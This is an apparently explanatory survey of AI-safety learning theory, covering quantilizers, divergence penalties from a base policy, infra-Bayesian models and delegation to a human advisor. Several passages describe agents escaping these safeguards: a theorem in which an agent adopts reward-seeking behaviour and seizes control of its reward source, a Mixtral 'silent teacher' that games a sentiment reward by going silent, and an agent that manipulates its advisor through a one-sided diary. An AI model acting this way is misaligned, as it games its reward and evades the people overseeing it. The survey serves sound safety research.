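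The agent could instead quantilize once over complete plans, which brings the factor back to $1/q$. But it can then be selective only once, so with $q = 0.01$ it performs like someone whose plan is among the best 1% of human plans, however many steps the plan has.

Kosoy's version for sequential problems, called quantilal control, lets the agent choose a whole policy and assumes that harm comes from penalties attached to states of the world. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\eta$ be the largest average penalty that the designers think the baseline might incur. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share the agent increases most. If the baseline spends 2% of its time there and the agent spends 10%, the agent's penalty is $5\eta$. A quantilal policy therefore maximizes

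$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)}.$$

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time. The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the state, and that the state includes everything the harm depends on. In the kitchen whose state leaves out the stove, the agent could spend the usual amount of time in each state and still always leave the stove burning.

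### Rare feats and rare disasters

Even for a single choice, a one in 100 chance of a catastrophe may be far too high. A larger $q$ reduces the risk but makes the agent less useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by drawing samples from a model of human behaviour and keeping the best one. With one sample, the result is only as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the baseline.

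Suppose the baseline solves such a problem once in a million attempts. To solve it half the time, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of at most two in a million, which can make any disaster up to 500,000 times as likely as in the baseline. To keep the risk of a disaster below 1%, the designers would need a baseline that causes disasters in fewer than one in 50 million attempts. So the method works well when disasters are much rarer in the baseline than the successes the designers want. Asking the model to imitate an exceptionally capable person would make those successes more common, but it would also change the baseline, and the designers would have to check its safety again.

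An agent that aims for a satisfactory result might achieve it by building another agent that maximizes. Taylor argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if it would be bizarre under the baseline. This is convincing if the baseline is drawn from stock traders, but less so if it is drawn from AI researchers, who train optimizers as part of their job.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A contributor to a discussion published by Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

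### Penalizing divergence from a base policy

Developers of language models use a related method. They first train a model, called the base policy, to predict text, much of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the model's reward while penalizing it for departing from the base policy. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\pi_0$, measured in nats. For a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, this divergence is at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, because the quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as the base policy does.

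However, a limit of 4.6 nats allows much more harm than the quantilizer does. The divergence is an average over actions, so an agent can make one action vastly more likely if it otherwise stays close to the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 choices, a policy within 4.6 nats of it can cause one 57% of the time, whereas the quantilizer can cause one at most 1% of the time.

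Some other measures are worse. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers total variation distance, which depends on how much probability the agent moves between actions. An agent that may move 1% of the probability can give a 1% chance to something the base policy would never do. But if the agent's divergence from the base policy is finite, anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

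A policy that stays close to the base policy may also keep its faults. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, argue that common training methods can fail to correct shortcuts that a model learned in pre-training. Their method learns which choices lead to the highest reward after subtracting the penalty for departing from the base policy, and guides the base policy towards them. This should help when the reward is right, but if the reward is wrong, optimizing it more effectively can make the result worse. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward followed roughly a downward-opening parabola as the policy moved away from its base.

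### What an imitator can't rule out

In practice, the base policy is a model that has learned to predict people, so a divergence limit is less reassuring than it would be if the base policy were a trusted person. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people the model imitates.

Suppose a person never sends a certain email, but the imitator's uncertainty leaves a 1% chance that she will. The imitator is still a good predictor, because the person's divergence from it is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes sends the email. A quantilizer that uses the imitator as its baseline has the same problem, because its bound is a multiple of the imitator's 1% chance of sending the email instead of the person's zero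 chance.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how far an agent can exploit this. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any program that predicts the person well, some slightly longer program makes the same predictions until a certain event first happens, and then predicts that she will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. Until the event, both programs fit the evidence equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change.

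If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program is at least $2^{-20}$ (about one millionth) times as probable as the original. The same is true of every program in the imitator's hypothesis space, so after the event the imitator must assign the reward-seeking behaviour at least that probability. An agent can therefore adopt this behaviour and continue it for the rest of its life with a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. If the best way to get reward is to seize control of whatever supplies it, the agent can do so even if the people being imitated never would.

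The agent has to wait for an event that is both new and simple to describe. Such events become harder to find as the training data grow, but only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

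This problem arises even though the imitator's hypothesis space is well-specified for any demonstrator that a computer could simulate. The space also includes simple policies that no person would follow, and the imitator can't rule them out in new situations. The theorem doesn't directly cover real language models, which are not ideal Bayesians, but Cohen and colleagues see it as a reason for concern about more careful and open-minded learners in general.

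### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the unmodified model played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The unmodified model was also the base policy, and the agent's design guaranteed that its total divergence from that policy stayed within a limit of 10 or 20 nats in each conversation.

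With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Since empty replies take up little space, the agent could collect many of these rewards. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model assigned a fairly high probability to further silence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't do all of this, but it still used most of its budget to move towards silence.

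If a teacher kept responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in one conversation out of 22,000, an agent could always do the same while diverging from people by about 10 nats, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. Cohen and colleagues think even that rate is implausibly high, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitates them.

With the same total budget, longer conversations had about as much silence in the 10-nat case and more in the 20-nat case, because more of the conversation took place after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look at total divergence instead of divergence per token. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' about 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

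The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The theorem also requires high-reward policies to be simple in general, which the experiment doesn't confirm. But it shows that an agent can use a modest budget to switch to a simple behavior and keep doing it.

### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It keeps a set of still-plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.5 each. The imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the person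 is. An agent's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person.

This guarantee requires the person's true policy to be among the models the imitator considers from the start. Designers also need some idea of that policy's prior probability, because they must set the cutoff for plausible models low enough to keep it. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) makes a similar assumption in its guarantee for ordinary imitation, which requires the set of policies to include a smoothed version of the expert's own. Designers therefore still need a well-specified hypothesis space, but for the person's behaviour instead of her reward. They can at least compare predicted behaviour with what she does, though only in situations that have occurred.

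A low cutoff keeps more models in the set, so the imitator asks for help more often. The requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained this way. They suggest approximating the ideal version with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

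## Can an agent learn with models that describe only part of the world?

Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator works only if one of its models is exactly right about the person it imitates. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, relaxes this requirement by letting a hypothesis specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The hypothesis is true as long as the features it specifies are right. The agent plans for the worst case among the possibilities left open.

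### Scoring a policy by its worst case

An ordinary hypothesis is a single environment, which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An incomplete model is a set $\Phi$ of environments, and the agent has no probabilities for which of them is real. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The value of a policy is its expected reward in the environment that suits it least,

$$V_\Phi(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in \Phi} \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi),$$

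and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value.

Suppose a risky treatment cures patients with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and a cure is worth 1. A safe treatment is always worth 0.5. The risky treatment is worth 0.4 in the worst case, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule chooses the safe one. An agent that replaces the interval with a single estimate of 0.65 chooses the risky one. If the true probability is 0.4, the worst-case agent does better by 0.1 per patient, but if it is 0.9, that agent does worse by 0.4. The worst-case rule can therefore lose more than it gains. The argument for the rule is that the agent may have no good reason to prefer 0.65 to any other number in the interval, and that the probability may change from patient to patient in ways the agent can't foresee.

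The set has to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted mixture of its members. This requirement doesn't affect the agent's choices, because a mixture can't be worse for a policy than the worst environment in it.

Many people treat ignorance in a similar way. In the experiment behind the Ellsberg paradox, they can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half black, or from one with unknown proportions of red and black. A winning bet pays 100. People tend to value either bet on the first urn above either bet on the second. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) points out that no single prior for each urn can explain this, because the values of the red and black bets on each urn would have to add up to 100. But if the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on it is worth 40 in the worst case, while each bet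 on the first urn is worth 50.

An agent can also give ordinary probabilities to several incomplete models and average their worst-case values. Suppose it gives 80% to the estimate of 0.65 for the risky treatment and 20% to the model that allows the whole interval, where the worst case is 0.4. The treatment is then worth $0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, so the agent uses it. It would switch to the safe treatment if the weight on the interval rose above 60%. Designers can adjust an agent's caution by changing these weights, but they have to justify the weights they choose.

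### Keeping to a plan as evidence comes in

Learning something new can cause problems for an agent that judges plans by their worst case. Suppose a package has to cross a river. Only one of two bridges is open, and the agent has no probability for which one. A coin toss decides whether the agent or its colleague makes the delivery. The colleague always takes the north bridge, while the agent can take the south bridge or a slow ferry. Crossing an open bridge is worth 1, arriving at a closed one is worth 0, and taking the ferry is worth 0.4.

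| The agent's plan | North bridge open | South bridge open | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the south bridge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the ferry | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to take the south bridge. Suppose the coin then picks the agent. If the agent now ignores its colleague and considers only the worst case of its own delivery, the south bridge is worth 0 and the ferry is worth 0.4, so it takes the ferry. But an agent that does this has in effect followed the second plan from the start, which lowers its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.2.

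Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by still counting the value of the branch that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain the rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. For each environment, the agent stores a set of probabilities and a number called an offset. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent drops them and adds the value it expected from them to the offset. If the agent's own delivery is worth $x$, the score is $0.5x + 0.5$ when the north bridge is open and $0.5x$ when the south bridge is open. In the worst case, the south bridge still scores 0.5 and the ferry 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one environment, the offset is the same for every action, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

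Without this consistency, an agent could lose a guarantee it had at the start just by learning something. The result may still seem odd to someone who cares only about this package, because the agent drives to a bridge that may be closed in order to balance a journey that its colleague never made.

### What it means to learn an incomplete model

A learning agent considers a whole class of incomplete models and doesn't know which of them are true. Its regret for a model $\Phi$ is

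$$\mathrm{Reg}_\Phi(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \min_{\mu \in \Phi} \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi') - \min_{\mu \in \Phi} \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi).$$

In her 2018 research agenda, Kosoy calls a class of incomplete models learnable if there is a policy for each planning horizon such that, for every model in the class, average regret per step approaches zero as the horizon grows. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, require a definite rate, with total regret over $T$ rounds growing no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1.

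Ordinary regret compares the agent with someone who knew the true environment, while the new regret compares it with someone who knew only the true incomplete model and wanted the best guarantee. In the treatment example that guarantee is 0.5, so an agent that always uses the safe treatment has no regret, even if the risky one cures 90% of patients.

The bound has to hold for every model in the class, and several can be true at once. This makes it a better standard than it would be if the class contained only one vague model. Suppose the class also includes a model on which the risky treatment cures between 85% and 90% of patients, and the treatment actually cures 87%. Then both models are true, and low regret for the more precise one requires the agent to earn at least about 0.85 per patient. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret for every model earns at least roughly as much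 as the best guarantee that any true model offers.

### True models of a complicated city

In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm controls a city's traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Whether people go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, so nobody can give reliable odds. The models specify only the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips along the third road, not how people choose between the beach and the cinema. The algorithm has to learn these two averages and find settings that keep waiting times low however people divide their trips.

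Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.3 in some unit, each cycle of the lights lasts a minute, and no light can be red for more than 90% of the cycle. A driver at a light that is red for a fraction $r$ of the cycle waits $r^2/2$ minutes on average. If every light is red half the time, the total waiting time is 0.15, wherever people go. An algorithm that assumed everyone was going to the beach would keep the cinema road's light red most of the time. The total would be 0.10 if everyone did go to the beach, but 0.31 if everyone went to the cinema.

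The algorithm could never simulate the whole city, but one of its models can still be true because the models specify almost nothing about the city. Appel and Kosoy suggest a similar approach for a household robot, whose models could give fixed probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for what people do.

Incomplete models also offer a way around the grain of truth problem. Alice can have a true model of Bob that doesn't specify his strategy, and Bob can have one of Alice, so neither has to simulate the other. But each can then count only on the result they could get against an opponent trying to defeat them. That is reasonable in chess, but it would be useless in the CIRL kitchen, where the robot's model wouldn't rule out the person spoiling every meal. To help her, the robot still needs a model of how her actions relate to what she wants, though that model can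 be partial.

The other player's behavior can also depend on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues tested this with Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing 1. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Taking only the closed box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and their agent chose correctly both above and below this threshold. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule but not its ability to learn.

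### Doing at least as well as a given policy

In an incomplete model, an environment is either possible or not. A graded model, which Kosoy calls fuzzy, allows degrees in between. One way to express these is to give each environment $\mu$ an offset $b(\mu)$, like those in the updating rule, and to score a policy by

$$\min_\mu \left[\mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi) + b(\mu)\right].$$

An environment with an offset of zero counts fully, while one with a very large offset never determines the minimum, so the agent can ignore it.

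Such a model can express the demand to do at least as well as some policy $P$, such as the user handling things herself. Scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and set $b(\mu) = 1 - \mathrm{EU}_\mu(P)$. Then $P$ itself scores exactly 1 in every environment. If the agent's score is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, it must satisfy

$$\mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\mu(P) - \epsilon$$

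in every environment. For example, suppose $P$ earns 0.6 in one environment and 0.2 in another. A policy that earns 0.5 in both scores 0.9 in the first and 1.3 in the second. Its overall score is 0.9, so its large gain in the second environment doesn't make up for its loss in the first.

This graded model can't be false, because it doesn't exclude any environment. The agent can always satisfy it by following $P$, if it knows $P$ and can carry it out. Matching every policy on a long list at once is much harder.

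### What the theorems guarantee

The simplest theorems concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. In Kosoy's version, the true model gives each arm a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent picks an arm, an adversary who knows the whole history picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The reward is a known function of the arm and the outcome. The adversary can simply represent whatever the model does not specify.

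Kosoy assumes that the average outcome satisfies certain linear equations with unknown parameters, as in the traffic example. Her algorithm keeps a list of the models that still fit the evidence, selects the one with the highest guarantee, and plays that model's best arm until the results narrow the list. It is thus pessimistic about what each model leaves open and optimistic about which model is true. If a model's guarantee is too high, the outcomes eventually rule that model out. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of arms. If the models are separated clearly enough, regret grows only as $\log T$.

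The restriction to equations matters because a designer's knowledge often takes the form of an inequality, for example that a treatment works at least 70% of the time. Kosoy describes a class of models with inequalities and $D$-dimensional arms for which regret must grow at least about as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With $D = 21$ the exponent is 0.9. Over a million rounds, $T^{0.9}$ is about 250,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. Inequalities don't cause this difficulty when there are only a few arms, because ordinary algorithms for adversarial bandits are enough.

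Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to problems in which each round can be an episode of many steps. Their method for learning from incomplete models works like a betting market. The algorithm's predictions are the odds, and each model has a bettor who bets against predictions inconsistent with that model. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If its predictions stayed inconsistent with the true model, that model's bettor would keep winning and eventually have more than the total, which is impossible. With 1,000 models and a 1% chance of failure, this limits the total error to about 12 on the paper's scale, however many rounds there are.

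A prediction can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. If the model implies that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8, the algorithm could keep predicting 0.9 forever. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a bettor that wins whenever rewards are lower than predicted.

They also analyse which classes are learnable. Roughly, they ask how much an agent could lose if its choices barely let it tell the true model apart from its current predictions. If this loss shrinks too slowly as the agent makes finer distinctions, no algorithm can learn the class at the rate they require.

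These results limit how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm, for a case in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. The algorithm starts with a small region of outcomes that it treats as possible, and enlarges the region when the average outcome falls too far outside it. An early version had a regret of $T^{2/3}$, and the language model GPT-6 Astra helped improve this to $\sqrt{T}$.

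| Setting | Growth of regret, ignoring logarithmic factors | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits (Kosoy) | $\sqrt{T}$ | None given |
| Linear bandits, with a better constant (Appel and Kosoy) | $\sqrt{T}$ | None given |
| Episodes with a finite number of states and actions (Appel and Kosoy) | $\sqrt{T}$, improved from $T^{2/3}$ | None given |
| Linear bandits with ball-shaped arms and outcomes (Kosoy and Pathak) | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |

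The efficient case is narrow. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, and so probably intractable, if the space of outcomes is a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the natural shape when the models constrain the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, so the hardness result covers quite ordinary problems. Kosoy and Pathak also describe a class for which finding the best arm is easy once the true model is known, but learning which model is true is still hard.

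### Accepting an error term instead

Another approach keeps complete models and accepts that all of them are somewhat wrong. Regret then has a bound of roughly the form

$$C\sqrt{T} + c\,\varepsilon\, T,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the distance between the real environment and the closest model, and $C$ and $c$ are constants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites work by Zanette and colleagues as one of the few results on reinforcement learning without a well-specified space. With $C = c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the first term is 1,000 after a million rounds and the second is 20,000. The average loss never falls below 0.02 in such a bound, however long the agent learns.

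That may be acceptable if $\varepsilon$ is small. But Appel and Kosoy object that these bounds typically require the model to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail in some regions. A medical model that is perfect except for patients on blood thinners would have a large $\varepsilon$, and the bound could be useless even for the other patients. An incomplete model could leave outcomes unspecified for patients on blood thinners and still support a guarantee for everyone else.

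Agnostic learning, in the stricter sense, makes no assumption about the environment and tries to do nearly as well as the best policy on a given list. This is equivalent to low regret for a class of graded models, one for each policy on the list. Kosoy and Pathak note that in bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies, a bound of $\sqrt{10^6\,T}$ is larger than $T$ for the first million rounds, so it gives no useful guarantee until then. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually needs an impractical amount of data. Appel and Kosoy mention a family of problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must be exponential in the length of an episode. They avoid this by comparing the agent with a worst-case guarantee, which is a lower standard.

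### One of the models still has to be true

Incomplete models weaken the requirement that the hypothesis space be well-specified, but they don't remove it. Kosoy and Pathak say that the class must contain a true hypothesis, even though each hypothesis specifies only part of the environment. In the traffic example, a series of festivals might make the average number of leisure trips vary from week to week. None of the models would then be true, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

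The weaker requirement is still valuable because it is far easier to be right about two averages than about the behaviour of every driver. Designers can also include vaguer models as a fallback, such as one on which the average number of leisure trips can be anything between 0.5 and 0.7. The vaguest model, on which anything can happen, is always true, but it guarantees only what the agent could achieve against any environment. How useful the class is in practice therefore depends on how much its best true model guarantees. However, the vaguer models are often inequalities, which can be very slow to learn when there are many arms.

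### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it in risky and safe worlds. The agent repeatedly chose between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents it was compared with, the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky.

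| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as one with the right prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The arms differ by 0.4 per round in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to choosing the worse arm 99 times. The agent gave up nearly all the available benefit to avoid a rare danger.

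In another test, the success probabilities of two arms could change every round but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, and would have done so even if the first had kept succeeding more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward. An agent whose class included narrower models could do better when there was no such adversary, provided it had low regret for all of them. Their agent had no such guarantee, and they acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly with time.

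### Traps

The worst-case rule helps with a trap if the agent has a safe alternative. Take the two buttons from before, where the good one gives a reward of 1 per step. If hypotheses X and Y belong to the same incomplete model, pressing either button is worth 0 in the worst case, and pressing one at random is worth 0.5 per step. If the agent could get 0.6 per step by leaving both buttons alone, it would do that.

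If the agent has no safe alternative, it presses a button at random. It then has no regret, because nobody who knew only the incomplete model could guarantee more than 0.5. No useful regret bound was possible when X and Y were separate hypotheses. Combining them makes one possible only by lowering the standard the agent is held to, and the agent still ends up in the bad state half the time.

The theorems about bandits and episodes assume there are no traps, meaning mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can guarantee. They do this by requiring the true model to hold in every round, whatever the agent did before. The algorithms rely on this assumption because they learn by being optimistic. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, for example, may plan as if a bad outcome were impossible until it has seen something similar. In a bandit problem this wastes some rounds, but in surgery it could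 kill the patient. To deal with traps, Kosoy proposes having the agent hand over dangerous decisions to a person.

### Rewards that nobody observes

All of these regret bounds assume the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes. The traffic algorithm can do this by counting trips, but people often care about things the agent can't observe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the number of people with malaria as an example.

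An obvious workaround is to score each sequence of observations by the average utility the agent would expect given those observations. Kosoy objects that this average mixes different possible universes, whereas a regret bound is supposed to hold in each. In the earlier example of pain that patients forget, suppose exactly one of the two anaesthetics causes the pain, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either. Both drugs have the same score, so the agent has no regret by this score whichever one it uses. But if it uses the painful one, every patient suffers pain that the other drug would have prevented. Kosoy also points out that different agents observe different things, so utilities defined on observations can't be used to say that a user and an AI want the same outcome.

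An incomplete model can include a hidden reward, because an agent can calculate a worst case for something it never sees. If the first drug causes pain in 2 to 10% of operations and the second in 3 to 4%, an agent using the worst-case rule chooses the second. But no observation will ever narrow these intervals. Replacing them with several more precise models doesn't help, since two of these models could predict the same observations but differ on which drug is better. As with the buttons, no agent can then have low regret under both models.

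One proposed answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the universe instead of the agent's observations, so a utility function can refer to things the agent never sees. Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation builds on it, but she describes the protocol as hypothetical. Infra-Bayesian physicalism lets designers state what they want the agent to achieve, but the agent still needs evidence about it, such as the experiments in Kosoy's work on imperceptible rewards or the user's answers. If the agent relies on the user's answers, it needs a true model of how they relate to what the user believes and wants, although that model can also be incomplete.

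## Can deferring to a person replace a correct prior?

An agent facing the two-button trap can't tell by itself which button is fatal, but it could let someone who knows press one. Its two hypotheses predict different choices by this person, so the agent can safely learn which button is fatal by watching one press. The agent then has to rely on assumptions about the person instead of the buttons. Theorems about such agents differ in how competent the person has to be, and in whether the true hypothesis still has to be among those the agent considers.

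### A merely sane advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what she does. Each of its hypotheses describes both an environment and the advisor's policy in that environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can observe its reward.

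Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the best value attainable from state $s$ and $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ the best value attainable after taking action $a$ there, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent plans further ahead, and the loss $V - Q$ from an ordinary mistake shrinks to zero. The loss from a trap doesn't. An advisor is $\epsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every situation:

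- She never takes an action whose loss stays above zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.
- With probability greater than $\epsilon$, she takes an action whose loss is negligible even compared with a single step's reward.

She can waste most of her time, as long as she avoids traps and occasionally does the right thing.

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. From time to time it samples one according to its current probabilities and works out which actions would be nearly optimal if that hypothesis were true. Roughly, it takes such an action only if the advisor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis. If the hypotheses disagree about this, it lets the advisor act instead. It then updates its probabilities based on what the advisor does, and deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff $\delta$.

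As long as the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, every action the agent takes is one that the real advisor might have taken, so none of these actions can be a trap. The agent could delete the true hypothesis by bad luck, but the probability of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most $(N-1)\delta$. If the true hypothesis was never on the list, the argument fails, because the advisors in the agent's hypotheses may all be willing to take an action that the real advisor would never take.

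The agent also becomes independent. It hands over only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so her choices carry information. Identifying one of $N$ hypotheses takes at most $\ln N$ nats of information, and each handover supplies a minimum amount on average. The expected number of handovers is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\delta\,\ln\!\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}\right)}.$$

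With six hypotheses, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 4,700 handovers, and the agent has at most a 5% chance of dropping the true hypothesis. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 lowers that bound to 0.5% but raises the number of handovers to about 47,000.

Kosoy chooses the cutoff to balance these losses and obtains a regret bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where total reward is at most 1. Up to a constant factor, the bound is 0.1 for an agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead and 0.01 for one that plans 100 million steps ahead. The bound compares the agent with the best policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor. With a countably infinite list of hypotheses, regret still approaches zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

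### When the advisor also has to reveal the reward

Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers an agent that can't observe its reward and must infer it from the advisor's choices. This setting is a special case of a CIRL game. The environment can be of any kind, and the list of hypotheses can be countably infinite. But one of the hypotheses must be true, and the advisor must be much more rational than a sane one. An advisor who follows the exponential choice rule is rational enough if her reliability $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead.

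The exponent comes from balancing two kinds of loss. The agent acts alone if some action has an expected loss below $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/3}$, and otherwise hands over to the advisor. Over about $t$ steps, it loses at most about $t \times \beta^{-1}t^{-1/3} = t^{2/3}/\beta$ through its own choices. It hands over at most about $t^{2/3}$ times, and each handover loses about $1/\beta$ because the advisor isn't perfect, so these losses also total at most about $t^{2/3}/\beta$. Both losses vanish only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. An agent that plans a million steps ahead would hand over at most about 10,000 times, or on 1% of the steps.

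A commenter asked how this could be safe, since an advisor who follows the exponential choice rule has some chance of choosing a trap. Kosoy replied that this chance goes to zero as the planning horizon grows. The answer is mathematically sound, but it depends on an advisor who becomes more careful whenever the designers lengthen the horizon. At a million steps, her chance of choosing a trap has to be of the order of $e^{-10{,}000}$, and lengthening the agent's horizon doesn't make a person that reliable.

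Kosoy illustrates the benefit with three actions: one is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1. An advisor might choose the one that earns nothing nearly as often as the one that earns 1, and so get little more than half of the attainable reward. The agent gets nearly all of it by observing which action she chooses most often and then repeating that action.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior assumes her beliefs are well calibrated, the agent approaches the policy that is best according to those beliefs. This is essentially the standard of subjective regret, so the agent again inherits her errors.

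### Situations that only the agent could create

The advisor has to be sane after every possible history, including histories she would never have brought about herself. One critic gives the example of an AI that is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to someone who doesn't understand reactors. Her next action may be a disaster even though she has never made a serious mistake in her own life.

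Kosoy agrees that this is a real problem. She suggests having the advisor keep a diary of her reasoning, which counts as part of the environment. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first writing down an explanation that she understands, so an agent that does only what she might do would have to write one too. If the agent then handed control to her, she could read the diary and carry on. However, Kosoy doesn't think this protects well enough against manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it. She hopes to address this by having the agent debate its own plans, in a way similar to the rebuttals in dialogic reinforcement learning.

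The theorems allow for corrupt states, in which the advisor or the reward signal stops being reliable, for example because someone has taken over the advisor's communication channel. The agent avoids these states because it treats them as inescapable and giving no reward. But the theorems also require that the advisor stay out of corrupt states, and that some nearly optimal action be certain to avoid them. Kosoy calls this unrealistic for people, and says it rules out one of the main uses she has in mind for AI, which is preventing catastrophes that people can't reliably avoid themselves.

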